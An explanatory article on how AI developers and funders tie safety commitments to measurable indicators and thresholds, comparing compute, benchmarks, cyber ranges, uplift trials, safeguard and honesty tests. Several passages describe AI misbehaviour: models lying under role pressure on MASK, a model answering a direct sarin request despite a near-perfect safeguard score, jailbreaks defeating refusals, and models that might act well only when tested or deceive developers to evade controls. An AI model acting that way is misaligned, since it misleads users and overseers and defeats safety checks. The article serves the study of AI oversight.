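# Tying AI safety commitments to measurable indicators: triggers for staged release and for funding

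## What does it mean to tie a safety commitment to an indicator?

A conditional safety commitment is a promise whose terms depend on a future measurement. For example, an AI developer might promise to withhold a model from the public if the model scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous knowledge, or a funder might promise a research institute a second payment if the institute's safeguard blocks enough attacks. Each promise relies on an indicator, an observable quantity used as a sign of something that can't be observed directly, such as risk or safety. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the promise takes effect. The indicator, the threshold and the rule for deciding whether the threshold has been crossed together form a trigger. Most written triggers in AI appear in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish to state which capabilities call for which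 safeguards.

### One condition, taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to withholding a model from outside users if the model can give people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help towards making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI will withhold the model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and will guard the model against theft in the meantime.

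The danger of concern is terrorism by non-state actors. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can measure that danger before an attack happens, so OpenAI uses a capability as a proxy, namely the model's ability to help a novice. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves at a task with the model than without it. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI labels this one "High". OpenAI then uses scores on automated tests as the indicator of that capability. The tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions on how to rescue a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong.

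OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for the scores in advance, but the passage that introduces them gives no figures. Someone who reads only the framework therefore cannot tell what score would meet a threshold.

OpenAI's own staff test every model covered by the policy before deployment. They use a version that almost never refuses a question, with the strongest settings and tools available, because a determined attacker would look for the same. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which weighs the scores together with all other evidence, so the rule is looser than the word "threshold" suggests. The group may conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold or that it has not, or it may order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by an outside evaluator. It then recommends a response, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects,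 with oversight from a committee of the board.

To lift the condition, staff write a second report that lists each way the harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well those safeguards performed and what risk remains. If the advisory group is confident that the safeguards suffice, it recommends release. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

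Other developers have written conditions with much less room for judgment. xAI (2025), the maker of the Grok models, promised "quantitative thresholds". A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes two of them: xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and only if it was dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on a test called MASK. Anyone with the test results can check such a condition. The post's complaint is that meeting it proves very little about safety, and for a limit that tolerates dishonesty in nearly half of cases the complaint is hard to answer. A precise number makes a promise checkable and leaves open whether the indicator was worth measuring. (xAI has since issued a new framework, dated 30 June 2026.)

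The two examples also differ in what they measure. A key risk indicator measures how much danger a model poses, such as its score on OpenAI's weapons tests. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, such as the share of restricted queries that xAI's model answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) combines the two in one rule. Once a key risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching key control indicator must meet its own threshold, and a developer that cannot achieve this should pause development or deployment. OpenAI's condition has both parts, since the company also sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard.

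### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its framework, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its own on 17 May 2024. Four days later, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to define the thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, to explain how they had chosen them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below them. Four more companies joined later. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published policy. A working trigger needs both a capability threshold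 and a condition for halting deployment, but only eight of the twelve policies contain both. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes similar legislation in New York and Illinois. The policies change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and November 2026.

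### The case for waiting, on conditions

Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest statement of the reasoning in a 2024 primer on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment. He had worked with METR the year before on the policies he was defending. In his general form, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays deployment or even development until it does.

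His worked example defines the novice more strictly than OpenAI's does. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The capability he calls a tripwire is advising this person so well that an attempt to make and release a catastrophic weapon would have a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can manage neither should not keep the model.

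Making the commitment conditional delays the safeguards until the danger is there. Strong safeguards are expensive and slow down useful products, and in 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably lacked the capability. A condition also lets people sign the same commitment when they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can sign because the safeguards would be due then, and someone who doubts it will ever arrive expects to spend little on anything but the tests. Inside a company, the condition works as a deadline, because the security team must be ready by the time models are forecast to reach the tripwire.

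A commitment tied to an indicator depends on having enough warning. Suppose the safeguards take nine months to build and the trigger fires three months before a model gains the capability. The developer then has to stop for six months or go on unprotected, and each month the trigger is delayed adds a month to the gap. Karnofsky proposes a "buffer", which means acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. Google DeepMind's framework has the same margin. In 2024 the company promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reaches a critical level. In the framework's second version, each set of evaluations has a lower alert threshold, and crossing it starts closer testing. With a buffer, developers will sometimes prepare for a danger that is still far off, which reduces what they save by making the commitment conditional.

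Karnofsky's sequel, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), gives criteria for a good tripwire. No tripwire is needed for a safeguard that is quick and cheap, because a developer should adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. The possible damage also has to be very large. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Tripwires are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, because there is no single moment when the tripwire should trigger.

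He also conceded several points to critics. Tests will probably never rule out a dangerous capability completely, so people who think the risk is both huge and imminent will find the scheme too lax. The most important risks may be ones for which nobody has written a tripwire. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, so he wanted regulation to take over. Until then, he suggested, a company could add an escape clause that frees it if a competitor without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. Companies may not sign without such a clause, but it makes the commitment depend on rivals' conduct as well as on the indicator. OpenAI's provision about less careful developers has a similar weakness, though OpenAI limited it with conditions.

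### The capability and the test for it

Karnofsky distinguished a tripwire, which describes what a model can do in the world, from the test used to check for it. Much of the difficulty with triggers is in judging from a test score whether a model can do what the tripwire describes.

The perfect test for his example would be to hand novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody will run that, so he went through substitutes, starting with the most faithful:

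- Novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. This is informative, but costly and slow.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices over a chat channel. The transcripts show where novices get stuck, and evaluators can turn those moments into quick automated questions.
- The model answers written questions about biology and chemistry. Most tests in 2024 were of this cheap kind.

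Cheap question-and-answer tests can show that a model very likely lacks a capability, but not that it has one. A model that could guide a novice through the whole process could surely answer the questions, but a model that answers them may still be unable to guide the novice. The tests were good enough as long as models failed them, which is no longer the case in biology. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. Karnofsky had proposed "limit evals" for this situation, the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. He argued that if a model passes, developers should assume the danger is present, even though the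 model might turn out harmless in the real world, because no better test would remain.

A trigger can raise a false alarm by firing when the danger is absent, or miss an alarm by not firing when the danger is present. One cause of false alarms is memorisation, where a model saw the test questions or similar ones during training and repeats answers it could not have worked out. A trigger can miss a danger because the evaluators prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

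OpenAI also wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", the standard measures of false alarms and missed dangers. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm. Suppose four of twenty models could help a novice build a weapon, and a test flags six models, including three of those four. Precision is 3/6, or 50 percent, and recall is 3/4, or 75 percent. A developer following this trigger delays three harmless models and releases one dangerous one. In practice, nobody knows which models are dangerous, and very few have come near the capability, so a developer can aim for high precision and recall but can't show that its tests have them.

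A trigger can also fail by firing too late. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the moment the trigger fires. Leading indicators move before harm occurs, while lagging indicators record harm that has already occurred. OpenAI uses both labels, a little loosely, in its threshold for self-improving AI. Past that threshold, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. Its lagging indicator is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the company would build about three generations before the lagging indicator was met. The wait protects against mistaking a brief speedup for a trend, but the models keep improving in the meantime.

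### Holding back access, holding back money

A release condition holds back access to a model. Developers often apply several in a row to create a staged release, in which each step gives access to more people or with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in sealed computing environments with no live internet connection, then employees use it for practical work, and then outsiders get access. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

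A funding condition withholds money from an institution. Suppose a foundation promises a laboratory $10 million for work on safeguards, half of it now and half if independent testers find that the safeguard blocks 95 percent of harmful requests. The second half is a tranche, a part of a promised sum paid only when a condition is met. A funder can also tie money to danger instead of progress. For example, a government might promise to pay for defences once models reach a certain skill at cyberattacks. It would waste public money if the indicator wrongly showed that models had reached that level, and the defences would go unbuilt if the indicator failed to show that they had.

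The same indicator can be used in a release condition or a funding condition, but the parties' roles differ. Under a typical release condition, the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and earns the revenue if it concludes that the model is safe. A funding condition separates the party that pays from the party that has to show results. This removes one conflict of interest but creates a new problem, because the recipient needs the money and knows far more about its own work than the funder does.

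Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. A developer can shut down a model it offers over the internet, but it cannot recall weights it has published, and anyone who has them can remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A foundation rarely recovers money that a laboratory has spent, but it can still withhold the next payment.

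## Which indicators can trigger a release or funding decision?

A trigger works only if its indicator changes when the danger changes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives three criteria for choosing a key risk indicator. The indicator must be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum, because a test that every new model passes can't separate a dangerous model from the rest. Other researchers must have validated that it measures what it is meant to measure. Its tasks must also be relevant to the risk, meaning that they match the steps someone would take to cause the harm and that experts in that field have confirmed the match.

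Murray and colleagues judge validation by how often researchers cite a benchmark and whether it appears on influential leaderboards. This is weak evidence, since a popular benchmark can be a poor one. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues apply the same criteria but look for independent replication, which is stronger evidence but harder to obtain.

An indicator that meets all three criteria can still be a bad trigger if the result arrives too late, the measurement costs too much, or nobody outside the company can check it. No candidate indicator does well in every respect.

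### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations. The developer chooses the number of weights and tokens when it plans the training run, so it knows the total before there is a model to test.

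Legislators have used this early notice. California's law on frontier AI, in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. New York and Illinois adopted the same 10^26 threshold, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

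No US federal rule now uses a compute figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations for some duties, but the government has since rescinded it. A newer order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary scheme and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. Bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would base its full licensing scheme on a company's revenue and AI spending, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

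A developer that crosses one of the state thresholds has to publish and report more, but it may still release the model. That is a sensible limit on the use of compute, which tracks danger only loosely. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepts compute as a proxy because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses small models with dangerous skills. It also flags large models that are harmless. The Forum concludes that compute is at best a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

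The threshold also covers more models every year. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, many models above the threshold will be far behind the most capable ones. Regulators in Europe and the US set thresholds ten times apart for much the same concern, as one would expect with an indicator so weakly tied to danger.

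### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers can run on any model. The framework that xAI (2025) updated in December lists four benchmarks for dangerous knowledge and skills. The Virology Capabilities Test contains practical laboratory questions written by dozens of virologists. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. In BioLP-bench, the model has to find the one error that will ruin a laboratory procedure. Cybench contains 40 professional-level hacking challenges. The scores serve as a proxy for how much the model could help an attacker.

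Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks as their main source of evidence because a developer can run one automatically and cheaply on each new model, and the results remain comparable across models. They excluded benchmarks in which another AI system grades the answers, because changing the grader invalidates the older scores. Triggers also need scores that stay comparable, since a commitment may have to last for years.

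Many benchmarks soon fail the first criterion. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because the best models already solve about 93 percent of it. They preferred CyberGym, whose 1,507 tasks come from real software vulnerabilities and whose best published success rate was about 20 percent. However, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on a subset of CyberGym in OpenAI's own test software. A promise to act when a model passes 50 percent on CyberGym would therefore be ambiguous unless it named the task set and the test software.

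The required success rate matters just as much. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled human. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a length of at least 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate. thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes a reading of the same results in which the length falls below 4 hours at 80 percent success and below 5 minutes at 99 percent. The 50 percent figure is more informative for a developer worried about an attacker who can retry, while the 99 percent figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust the model with unsupervised work.

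An outsider can rerun a public benchmark, but usually only on the public version of the model, which refuses dangerous questions. The resulting low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. To check the developer's own figure, an outsider needs access to the version without refusals.

### Simulated attack ranges

An attack range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into, step by step, without human help. Performance on it is a proxy for the ability to carry out a real cyberattack. It is a more relevant test than a set of separate puzzles because a real attacker has to complete a chain of steps, and failing at any of them can end the attempt.

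Anterola and colleagues chose a 32-step attack on a corporate network as their main cyber indicator. In the results they compiled, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, though with a smaller budget than later models had. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 16 steps in February 2026 but never finished the attack. GPT-5.5 then completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 runs, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. Both models averaged 22 steps, so a trigger based on average steps would not distinguish them, even though Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack three times as often.

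With so few runs, chance can strongly affect the result. Anterola and colleagues calculate that 2 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 percent. Ten failures in ten runs are also weak evidence that a model can't do the task, because a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time will fail all ten about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power).

Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards should apply once the lower end of the estimated range for a model's attack success rate rises above zero. They intend this to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the outcome, but under the statistical method they name, one successful run is enough to raise the lower end above zero. That may be acceptable for a safety trigger, since one completed attack proves that the model can carry it out. But a developer who does fewer runs has a better chance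 of avoiding the trigger, so Anterola and colleagues are right to want the number of runs fixed in advance.

Results also depend on how much computation each run is allowed. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails at the tested limit may succeed for an attacker who uses more tokens. Results also change between versions of a model. The UK AI Security Institute first reported 3 completions in 10 for Mythos Preview and later 6 in 10, and thezvi notes that it had first tested an early version much weaker than the final one.

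On the three criteria, the range is relevant and was not yet saturated in July 2026, although 6 completions in 10 attempts left limited room for higher scores. Nobody had independently replicated the results by then, but an outside evaluator could do so with access to the model and a standard copy of the network. Checking whether the developer's safeguards would keep attackers from using the skill is harder, because the evaluator needs company records, such as those showing how often banned users get back in.

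### Human uplift trials

Benchmarks and attack ranges test only the model, whereas an uplift trial directly measures how much the model helps people. The trial gives one group the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compares how well they do. This makes it the most relevant indicator for misuse by novices. Murray and colleagues rank uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, as the most comprehensive evidence available.

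They still left both out of their method. Trials take a lot of money and staff to design and run, and each result applies to one model, which a newer one soon replaces. If a developer waited for a trial before every release, it would often hold back a model based on evidence about its predecessor.

Small groups also make results unreliable. Suppose 20 novices work with a model and 20 without, and 6 of the first group finish a difficult laboratory task against 2 of the second. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur in nearly one trial in four. A trial of this size could easily raise a false alarm or miss a real effect, and recruiting several times as many people multiplies the cost.

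Uplift trials are more useful for calibrating cheaper tests. If a trial shows that a model gives real help, developers can use its benchmark scores to estimate what level should worry them in later models. A trial can also suit a funding decision, because a foundation can usually wait months for a result, while a company with a finished product usually won't.

### Tests of safeguards, and xAI's answer rate

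Key control indicators measure whether the safeguards around a model with a dangerous skill hold. The simplest is the share of forbidden requests that the model answers. xAI published a threshold for this share in August 2025, when hardly any other developer published numbers. In a 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set their thresholds mostly in words. The main exceptions at Anthropic and OpenAI were thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

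xAI's limit of 1 in 20 applied to restricted queries about biology and chemistry. The company built the set of queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and mixed in harmless ones. It kept the set internal, so outsiders knew the threshold but couldn't run the test.

An average over a fixed list is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, which can increase the risk, because a "jailbreak" (a phrasing that defeats the safeguards) may work on every question once someone finds it. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes this point and adds that xAI never said whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks.

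The post also describes a safeguard that failed despite a good score on the indicator. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0 or 1 percent of harmful queries, far below the limit. About a week after xAI published the framework, the model still complied when the post's author asked it directly for procedures to make sarin, a nerve gas. The author suspects that the test queries were unrealistic, perhaps because they stated the harmful purpose openly. One person's trial can't show how often the safeguard fails, but a safeguard that fails on a direct request should not score almost perfectly.

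Red-teaming gives better evidence than testing from a fixed list of attacks, because testers invent new attacks and adapt to the model's responses, as real attackers would. It also costs more and takes longer, and its results depend on the testers' skill, so a trigger based on it should specify who the testers are, how long they have and what access they get.

### Tests of honesty and of staying within instructions

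Safeguards against misuse don't help if the danger comes from the model itself. To assess the risk that people lose control of an AI system, developers look for tendencies such as deceiving users or exceeding instructions. xAI's other limit, a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark, applied to this risk. MASK compares what a model states under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally.

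In one MASK test, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester separately asks the model the same question without the role. If the two answers contradict, the model is counted as lying. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can lower its lie rate by evading more, without becoming more honest. Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied in 63 percent of cases and was honest in 14 percent. The rest were evasions and similar responses.

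The LessWrong post's main objection is that MASK measures the wrong thing. A model that says there are mammoths because its instructions push it to promote the zoo is being too obedient. The concern about loss of control is that a model with its own aims would behave well in tests to gain trust, and such a model could score perfectly on MASK. A low dishonesty rate therefore gives little reassurance, although a high one is still a bad sign. On Murray and colleagues' criteria, MASK fails on relevance, at least for this risk. The Future of Life Institute reached the related conclusion that xAI had not tied either of its thresholds to a specific threat scenario or safeguard.

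xAI also failed to keep to the threshold for long. According to the post, it released Grok Code Fast 1 the week after publishing the framework, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes it as a model for coding. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous skills than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Both claims may be true, but the framework contained no exception for either. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, was above or below the threshold depending on the setting, and xAI had not specified which setting counted. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47 percent when the model reasons before answering and 63 percent when it doesn't.

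xAI had begun with more ambitious plans. A draft that xAI (2025) issued in February contained placeholder thresholds for dangerous skills, such as 15 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists average 22.1 percent. The final framework replaced these with the two limits on answers and dishonesty, which xAI kept in the December update. In the current framework, xAI (2026) has dropped both. It still makes an acceptable level of risk a precondition for public release, but it now refers to "risk tiers" that it doesn't define and to an overall judgment of the evidence. The revision removes two poor thresholds without putting better ones in their place, and nobody outside can now tell whether a model has met the condition.

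Tests of whether a model stays within its instructions measure the danger more directly than MASK does, because they record actions. Testers give an AI agent a task in a sealed environment, tell it what it may access or change, and count the runs in which it exceeds those limits. xAI's current framework mentions simulated deployments of this kind but gives no acceptable rate of violations. As with honesty tests, a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

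### Incident counts

Counting actual harm avoids the problem of relevance. An incident report documents a real event that an AI system contributed to, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It is the standard lagging indicator, and because it follows the event, it comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Murray and colleagues found too few AI incident reports for reliable statistics and said that old reports provide little information about how new models behave. California's law should increase the number of reports, because it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of these incidents includes cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, so some incidents can serve as warnings before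 anyone is hurt.

An incident count depends on how hard people look. A developer that improves its monitoring will find more incidents even if its models have become safer, so a trigger based on the raw count would penalize better monitoring. Growth in use also distorts the count. If incidents double while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third. Outsiders can check the incidents that become public, but xAI points out that most conversations with AI systems are private, so third parties see less misuse than they would on a social network.

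### Audits and other process measures

Process measures describe what the company has done, such as whether it published a framework or let in an outside auditor, whereas the indicators so far describe a model or its effects. Process measures are usually quick to check and hard to dispute. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. A funder could similarly pay a tranche when an auditor signs a report.

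A company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with varied external testers, but neither shows that its models passed. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* even give partial credit for naming a measurable indicator without setting a threshold. California's law has a similar gap. It penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but, as Anterola and colleagues note, not for falling short of a standard common to all companies. A developer that makes vague promises is therefore less likely to be penalised than one that makes precise promises.

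Outside grades combine many process measures and can change quickly. In the 2026 index, xAI dropped from fourth to seventh place and received a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. But rank also depends on competitors, so a company could lose a payment tied to its rank without changing anything. An absolute requirement, such as a completed audit with no serious findings left open, avoids this problem.

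Some process measures come from a company's own records. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines the point at which AI agents do most of a developer's research as the point where giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, so the paper suggests tracking how much code the agents write, the length of the tasks they can handle and how helpful staff find them. It calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The company sees these signs early, but outsiders see only what it chooses to share.

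### The candidates compared

The times and costs in this table are rough.

| Indicator | What it measures | What it stands for | When a result is available | How it errs | Cost | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | General capability | Before training starts | Misses small, efficient models; flags large, harmless ones | Almost none | By estimate; the exact figure needs company records |
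| Benchmark score | Share of fixed tasks solved | Ability to help an attacker | Hours or days after a version exists | Saturation; memorised answers; differing test settings | Low | Yes for public tests, with access to a version that doesn't refuse |
| Simulated attack range | Steps or whole attacks completed | Ability to carry out a cyberattack | Days | Few runs; budget too small | Moderate | Partly, with access to the model and the range |
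| Human uplift trial | People's results with and without the model | Real help to novices | Weeks or months | Groups too small; model already replaced | High | Yes, if outsiders run or observe the trial |
| Safeguard test | Share of forbidden requests answered, or attacks that succeed | Protection against misuse | Days for a fixed list, weeks for red-teaming | Fixed lists miss new attacks | Low to high | Yes, unless the questions are secret |
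| Honesty or instruction test | Rate of lying or of exceeding limits | Risk of losing control | Hours or days | Measures a different tendency; model recognises the test | Low to moderate | Partly; settings must match |
| Incident count | Reported harm and near misses | Actual danger in use | After the event | Too few cases; depends on detection and amount of use | Low to count, high to investigate | Only for disclosed events |
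| Process measure | Steps the company has completed | Care taken over safety | As soon as the step is complete | Company completes the steps but the model is unsafe | Low to moderate | Usually, if documents are public or an auditor has access |

A release decision can use several indicators in sequence. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes developers typically checking for the dangerous ability first and the safeguards second. Developers can also use compute before both checks, to select the models worth testing. This sequence uses each indicator only for the question it suits, but a dangerous model that the compute filter misses never reaches the better tests.

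A funder has to consider who can influence the indicator. A research institute that builds safeguards can't influence how much compute a large developer uses, so payment for its work should depend on something it can improve, such as the results of third-party red-teaming. Money released for defences when danger rises should depend on an indicator that the recipients can't influence. An attack range run by an independent evaluator suits that purpose better than an incident count, because it can show the danger before the first serious attack.

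## How is the threshold on an indicator chosen?

A test score can serve as a limit only after someone connects it to an amount of harm. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out a method for this in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They developed it at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and took much of it from aviation and nuclear power.

### From a tolerable risk to a pair of thresholds

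The method starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, this combines an amount of harm with its probability over a period of time, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of $500 million in damage. If the harm is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario and quantify only its probability. For example, it might accept at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

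Campos and colleagues think regulators should make this choice, as they do in other dangerous industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. When their framework appeared in early 2025, no AI developer had stated such a tolerance. A developer still accepts some level of risk whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't tell what that level is.

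The developer then builds a risk model, which breaks the path from the AI system to the harm into steps and estimates the probability of each. Where data are lacking, the developer can use a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Campos and colleagues suggest asking which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company rose by 10 percentage points. Scores on a benchmark built from such tasks would correspond to stated changes in real-world risk, unlike scores on ordinary benchmarks.

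The developer then pairs each threshold on a key risk indicator with one on a key control indicator. Fixing any two of the risk threshold, the control threshold and the risk tolerance determines the third. Suppose the tolerance is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year, and a model with a certain test score would raise the chance to 4 percent without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove at least three quarters of the risk. If the best available safeguards remove only half, the developer has to stop at the test score where the risk without safeguards is 2 percent. Campos and colleagues expect the available safeguards to limit developers in this way often, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks.

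*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) illustrates the result with an invented example that pairs a threshold with a safeguard. Once a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must protect its weights at "security level 3" on a scale of resistance to theft. This is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that such links remain hard to establish. The threshold is also out of date, because the best models now score near the maximum on Cybench. It would apply to all of them and couldn't identify the ones that need stronger protection.

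A risk tolerance covers the developer's total risk, so the developer has to divide it among the different dangers. Otherwise it could accept ten separate 1 percent risks and end up with a total risk of nearly 10 percent. A company that wants to improve its models' coding could allow more risk from cyberattacks, but would then have to allow less from other dangers.

For very capable models, developers may have no way to meet the control threshold. Campos and colleagues argue that at some level of ability, tests can no longer show that a model is unable to cause harm, and the developer needs positive evidence that it won't. They use the term "assurance processes" for methods that would supply this evidence, and note that nobody had demonstrated one that gave high confidence. Their rule halts development when a developer can't meet the control threshold, so it would halt development of any model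 that needs such evidence.

The developer can do nearly all of this work before it finishes training the model, leaving mainly the measurements for the end. This limits delays, and the developer chooses the thresholds before it knows which ones the model will cross. But a threshold based only on capability doesn't account for how many people can use the model. SaferAI acknowledged that a fully adequate threshold would combine capability with the conditions of deployment, and left this for a later version.

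### Expected harm in a cyber example

Anterola and colleagues include the conditions of deployment in their calculation. They start from expected harm, the average amount of harm per year that a given kind of attack would cause:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, subtract the figure without AI from the figure with it, and multiply the difference by a number that represents how openly the developer releases the model. This number is 1 when any customer can use the model over the internet.

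One of their examples is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals break into a network and demand payment. Without AI, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at a cost of $4 million each. That comes to $100 billion. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of those would succeed. The added harm is:

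0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60 percent comes from the model's 6 completed attacks in 10 runs on the simulated corporate network. Anterola and colleagues describe all the parameters as illustrative assumptions and warn against using them in release decisions without independent validation.

Other plausible assumptions give very different answers. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, and got 8.4 percent instead of 60. With that figure, the added harm is only $1.7 billion. But the calculation counts only the extra attempts, so it assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If their success rate also rose from 50 to 60 percent, total harm would be 55,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $132 billion, and the added harm would be $32 billion.

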